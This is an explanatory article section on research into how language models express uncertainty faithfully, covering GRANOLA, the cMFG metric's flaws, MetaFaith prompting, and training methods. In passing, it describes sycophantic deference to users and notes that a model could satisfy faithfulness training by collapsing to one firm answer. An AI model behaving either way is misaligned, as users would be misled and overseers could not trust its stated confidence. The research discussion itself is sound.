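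### Giving a less specific answer

A model can sometimes avoid both hedging and refusing by giving a less specific answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva explored this in a 2024 paper on GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". The work began with cases like Mark Bils's birth date, where the team suspected that models had learned to prioritize the full-date format over accuracy.

Ordinary tests can't detect this problem because they usually accept only the most specific answer. According to Yona's talk, the team built a set of about 12,000 questions, each with roughly three acceptable answers, ordered from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Leslie Ash, these are Clapham, London and England. Any of them counts as accurate, but more specific answers score higher for informativeness.

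On this test, models consistently gave more detail than their confidence supported. Accuracy across all levels of detail stayed steady for obscure people and places, which suggests that the models still held some less precise information about them. The team then drew several answers to each question and merged them into one that all of them support. If the answers name three different districts of London, for example, the merged answer is "London". This raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average compared with ordinary answering, and led to fewer refusals than a method that declines when unsure.

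A less specific answer fits Yona's rule, since the model can state "London" firmly if every sample agrees on it. But this works only when the competing answers have something useful in common. If the model is split between Harold Pinter and Alex van Warmerdam as the screenwriter of *The Dress*, the only answer that covers both is something like "a writer". That would tell the user nothing, so the model still has to hedge.

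### Searching the web and resisting pressure

Many assistants can now look facts up, which might make the issue seem outdated. Yona's talk quotes a post by Jason Wei, lead author of the original SimpleQA benchmark, who expected research on hallucination through self-calibration to "die down". He thought letting models browse the internet was a much better solution.

Yona and colleagues respond that a model with search no longer needs to store every fact, but it still has to decide when to search, when to stop, and what to do if a web page contradicts what it learned in training. They propose that confidence should govern these decisions. A model would answer from memory when its confidence is high, search when it is low, and express doubt when a source conflicts with something it holds with high confidence. Studies they cite find that current search agents do not gauge their own confidence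 this way and search far more than they need to. Tests that grade only the final answer miss this problem, so Yona and colleagues recommend penalizing models that look up facts they could recall from memory or accept sources that contradict what they have learned.

This argument depends on how many resources a search takes. If it takes few, a developer might sensibly have the model check every factual claim. Relying on confidence is also risky, because a model that is sure of a falsehood would skip the search that could have corrected it. Yona's talk also lists an open problem, which is how to measure confidence when part of the uncertainty lies in the search engine and in how the model uses it.

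Yona also asks whether faithfulness could reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Suppose a model answers A half the time and B the other half, and the user says, "Are you sure? I really think the answer is A." The user has offered no evidence, so a model faithful to a stable 50–50 split should keep reporting both possibilities.

This argument depends largely on the model's confidence being stable. If researchers measure confidence by resampling after the user's message, a sycophantic model might give A in 18 of 20 answers. Stating A firmly would then be nearly faithful by Yona's measure, even though the model had only deferred to the user. A test that catches this would have to compare the model's confidence before and after the message, and allow for cases where the user gives a good reason to change it.

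## How well models do it, and what prompting and training change

In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues tested how faithfully five models expressed their uncertainty: Google's Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. These models are long out of date, but later studies still use the method. The questions came from PopQA, which asks for simple facts, many of them about obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which contains queries from real users. For each question, the team generated one answer by taking the model's most probable piece of text at every step. They then sampled 20 more answers at random to estimate the model's confidence. The team used Gemini Ultra to judge both decisiveness and contradictions.

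Yona and colleagues compare models using a measure they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort a model's answers into ten bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average the faithfulness scores within each bin, and then average the ten results. A plain average of all the scores would be a poor way to compare models, because a model that always answers firmly would score its average confidence, so one with an average confidence of 0.8 would get 0.8 without ever expressing doubt. Under cMFG, such a model gets about 0.5, however often it is confident.

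The team tried four prompts, with these ranges of cMFG across the five models:

| Prompt | PopQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer in one sentence | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Be less specific when unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge when unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge when unsure, with four worked examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

With the first prompt, no model hedged. Asking for hedges raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the experiment. Adding the examples lowered it to 0.53 but raised GPT-4 from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence, because the models hedged some claims they were sure of and firmly stated some they were unsure of. In her November 2025 talk, Yona concluded that "Prompting is not a panacea".

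The second prompt was unlikely to score well. If a model says "London" instead of "Clapham", the answer may move to a higher bin, but the firm answers left in the lower bins score as badly as before. Replacing doubtful claims with safer ones therefore barely raises a model's cMFG score.

The 2024 results also depend on a judge that did badly in a later check. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) added common hedges to 300 answers and compared the judge's decisiveness scores with survey data on how people read those phrases. Scores from the 2024 setup correlated at only 0.21 with the human ratings, compared with 0.665 for the team's new setup. That much noise would weaken any measured link between hedges and confidence, so the models may have hedged somewhat better than the 2024 scores suggest. It can't explain the result for the plain prompt, because those answers contained no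 hedges.

### How a model can score 0.75 and tell the reader nothing

The cMFG formula has a more basic weakness. Suppose a model gives every claim the same decisiveness c, and its answers are spread evenly over all levels of confidence. Its score is then:

cMFG = 1 − (c² + (1 − c)²) / 2

Firm answers (c = 1) score 0.5, as intended. But a model that hedges every claim to a decisiveness of 0.5 scores 0.75, although its wording never helps the reader tell a solid claim from a guess. The scores below are calculations from the published formula, not experimental results:

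| How the model words its claims | cMFG |
| --- | --- |
| Always firmly | 0.50 |
| Always with "I think" (decisiveness 0.8) | 0.66 |
| Always with a half-hedge (decisiveness 0.5) | 0.75 |
| At random, with every decisiveness from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.67 |
| In reverse, most firmly where it is least confident | 0.50 |
| Firmly above a confidence of 0.5, with "I think" below it | 0.60 |
| Exactly as its confidence warrants | 1.00 |

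Gemini Ultra's 0.70 is below the 0.75 that a model would get by hedging every answer halfway, but its hedges may still be informative. The model in the second-to-last row has informative hedges and scores only 0.60. Readers therefore can't tell much from a cMFG score below 0.75 about whether a model's hedges are informative, unless the score comes with a correlation or a plot of decisiveness against confidence.

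### Better prompts

*MetaFaith* is much broader than the 2024 experiment. Its first version tested 16 models on ten datasets, including mathematics, science exams and the detection of false answers. When not asked to hedge, the models again scored around 0.5 or lower. Simple requests to hedge helped, and their exact wording mattered little. Liu and colleagues added newer models in the published version. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.46 to 0.64 with the best simple prompt for each dataset.

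The team then tried twelve more elaborate strategies on five models. One prompt told the model to imagine itself as a light bulb that dims when it is unsure. Others offered a reward for faithful wording, assigned a shy personality, or asked the model to work through its answer step by step. The best scored up to about 0.08 higher than a simple request for hedges, but none worked consistently across models and datasets.

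What worked best was to tell the model that it was good at judging its own uncertainty. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write instructions that credit the model with "high metacognitive sensitivity", which here means an accurate sense of its own confidence. The most successful version added a list of hedges with matching probabilities, such as 0.87 for "highly likely" and 0.51 for "about even". On PopQA, the team also tested the two ingredients separately:

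| Model | Simple request | List of hedges only | Metacognitive wording only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Either ingredient on its own produced at least half of the gain, so the metacognitive wording helps but doesn't explain all of it. The list also gives the model something close to an answer key, because the list's probabilities come from the same survey that the team used to choose its judge.

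In the published version, a simple request for hedges raised the share of questions that models declined from about 1% to 7%. With the metacognitive prompts, the share was about 2%. Human judges preferred responses from the metacognitive prompts in 83% of comparisons with those from the simple request. The judges were three graduate students in language processing, who rated 120 examples and were told to ignore whether the answers were correct. Their preference shows that the hedging looked better to specialists, but not that it would help ordinary users make decisions.

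*MetaFaith* refines the 2024 verdict but doesn't overturn it. Prompts can improve the scores across many models, which the first experiment gave little reason to expect. But even the best PopQA result only matches the score a model would get by half-hedging every answer. The paper's first version reports correlations between decisiveness and confidence for the simpler prompts but not for the metacognitive ones. Most of these correlations are weak, and they compare averages across datasets, so they can't show whether a model hedges the right answers within a dataset.

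Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if they don't use them as people do. A model might write "likely" whenever its confidence is about 0.4, and a judge who reads the word as 0.7 would then mark it down unfairly. The study worked out what confidence each model attaches to each phrase. The phrases kept a somewhat consistent order of confidence across tasks, but the confidence behind different phrases was hard to tell apart once the task changed. A user therefore couldn't solve the problem just by learning what a model means by each phrase.

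### Scores that should be impossible

If a model's answers cover all ten bins, even the worst possible wording scores 0.25. Yet *MetaFaith* reports scores of 0.10 to 0.17 for SAR, a method that estimates confidence by giving more weight to the relevant words in an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 0.00 on one dataset.

Scores this low mean that some bins were empty, and the calculation could handle empty bins in two ways. If it skips them, firm answers that all have very low confidence will score close to 0. If it counts them as zero, a model that is perfectly faithful in the only occupied bin will score 0.10. The first version doesn't specify which rule it follows. Under either rule, the score depends on which confidence levels happen to occur, which cMFG was designed to avoid.

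This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that calibration methods can harm faithfulness. According to the published version, SAR lowered the confidence estimates and left decisiveness unchanged. The model's wording was no less honest than before, but the researchers were comparing it with lower estimates. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence estimates to fit accuracy, raised some scores for a similar reason. Neither result shows that better calibration makes a model's wording less honest.

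In a follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), again including Yona, acknowledge that cMFG is sensitive to the spread of a model's confidence scores, and they replace it with a revised version called cMFG*. With metacognitive prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 on the new metric, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. Greater general ability had not solved the problem of expressing uncertainty faithfully, at least in these models, which now have successors.

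### Teaching a model to hedge its own answers

Training can teach a model to hedge according to its confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues drew ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, used them to measure the model's confidence in each answer, and added a matching hedge. An answer with a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 became "likely", and one between 0.3 and 0.4 became "somewhat doubtful". They then trained the model on its own hedged answers, without needing to check whether any were true.

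Training worked better than prompting. On PopQA, cMFG rose from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B, from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B, and from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B. The 13B model scored almost as well on two question sets it was not trained on, with 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, and the mix of answers to each question barely changed.

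The model's score of 0.78 is only slightly above that of a uniform half-hedge, but its phrases ranged from "impossible" to "certain". Shuffling these phrases at random among its answers would give a score of about 0.63 (taking the middle of each phrase's confidence range). The gap between the two scores is good evidence that the hedges followed the model's confidence.

The wording itself is less convincing. Over half of this model's PopQA answers included "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This is meant as a guess that the model's other answers usually contradict, but a reader would take it as a denial. "My best guess is Roger Michell, but I'm very unsure" would give the same name without appearing to rule it out. The phrases are easy to change, and Eikema and colleagues got a slightly higher score, 0.80, with a different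 set. They also note that this training does not remove confident errors.

Another approach changes the model's internal activity while it writes. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), Ziwei Ji and others treat the uncertainty in a model's wording as a direction in that activity. Developers can shift the activity along this direction to make the wording more or less uncertain, but they need access to the model's weights. Liu and colleagues add that the method is hard to extend to new situations because it relies on probes defined in advance.

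### Rewarding accurate self-judgment

The highest scores so far come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training makes the better ones more likely. In the 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues first train a model to give each sentence a numerical confidence. The reward is higher when these numbers match the confidence measured from repeated answers, and it also depends on accuracy, calibration and format.

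The new element is a second judgment. The model predicts what share of its confidence numbers will turn out to be faithful, and the team compares this with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model predicts its own faithfulness more accurately. For example, if 80% of the numbers in such a response are faithful, the multiplier is 2 if the model predicted 80% and 1.75 if it predicted 30%. Responses with below-average faithfulness aren't adjusted this way, so good self-judgment can't make up for unfaithful confidence numbers.

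The team trained on only 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. These are the average results for Qwen3 8B:

| Method | cMFG* | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Metacognitive prompts | 0.63 | 51% |
| Training on its own hedged answers | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with self-judgment | 0.83 | 57% |

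Ordinary reinforcement learning scored well on PopQA (0.75) but as low as 0.20 on other datasets. With self-judgment, the score was at least 0.82 on every dataset. A plot for PopQA also shows that stated confidence followed measured confidence at all levels, whereas Eikema and colleagues' method struggled when confidence was low. The metacognitive prompts lack this kind of direct evidence.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B look similar, with a rise from 0.60 to 0.84, but the size of this rise is less certain. The scores listed for the untrained model and for metacognitive prompts are identical on every dataset to those in *MetaFaith*, which used the old metric.

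The trained model gives its uncertainty as numbers, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the response with suitable hedges. A developer can therefore change the style for a different audience without retraining, and human judges strongly preferred the result to the repetitive phrases from Eikema and colleagues' method. The rewritten responses were almost as faithful as the originals, scoring 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. But Yona's goal is a model that words its own claims faithfully, and this method uses a second model to do the wording.

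### Why the training can wear off

A hedged training example reflects the model's confidence when someone sampled its answers, so later training can make the hedge wrong. Suppose a model names five different directors for a film when asked repeatedly, and the training data therefore teaches it to call each one "unlikely". If later training teaches it the right name, it will give that name every time, and the old example would teach it to hedge an answer that no longer varies. The data can also be wrong for other models, because a question that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

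Developers can avoid this by drawing new answers and hedging them again whenever the model changes, but that takes time. Eikema and colleagues took 15 hours to create the data and about two and a half to train a model. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because it measures confidence from the model's current answers throughout training. But it would have to continue or restart after any later training that changed what the model knows.

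Later training can also damage the confidence signal. A model might answer a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If training rewards only A, the model may end up giving A every time, which raises its measured confidence to 1.0. That is fine if A is right. But training that rewards people's preference for one consistent, firm answer could have the same effect when A is wrong, and resampling would no longer show that the model had been unsure.

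It isn't clear how often this happens. The distortion that Kadavath and colleagues found after training on human ratings was largely reversible, so the information was still there. In *MetaFaith*, versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of its training have average cMFG scores of 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 with the best simple prompts. The later stages didn't make the wording less faithful, but cMFG can't show whether they removed some of the uncertainty that the wording should express.

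Training for faithfulness carries the same risk. A model can close the gap between its words and its confidence by changing either one, and a model that always gave the same answer in the same firm tone would be perfectly faithful. The 2026 method also rewards accuracy and calibration, which reduces the advantage of this shortcut. Eikema and colleagues tested for it by comparing the model's range of answers before and after training. That check would also be useful for the reinforcement-learning method, since Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%, so its answers changed along with its stated confidence.
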